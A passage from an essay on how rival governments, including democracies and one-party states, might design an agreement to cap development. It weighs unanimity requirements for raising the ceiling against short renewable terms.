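This is a disagreement about values, but not necessarily about political morality. Two democracies might disagree about the threshold while one of them agreed with a one-party state. Finke's third condition does involve political morality, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe for society. The Chinese Communist Party would consider losing power a catastrophe, while an American might consider it progress. Mass unemployment might be easier to agree on, though governments would still differ over how much of it was tolerable and who should bear the burden.

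A pluralist would therefore leave that condition out, or let each government judge it for its own country. The parties could also require unanimous approval to raise the ceiling, so that each could apply its own test without having to agree on reasons. But the most fearful party could then block any increase, and so could a party that had no fears but wanted to keep its rivals from advancing. Others could lose patience and withdraw from the agreement.

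An agreement with a short term lapses unless every party chooses to renew it. That protects sovereignty better but lets the least worried party end the limit for everyone. Neither procedure requires agreement on how people should be governed. Both work better if the parties roughly agree on what evidence would change their minds, and they would do well to work this out before signing, when neither yet knows which side the evidence will favour.
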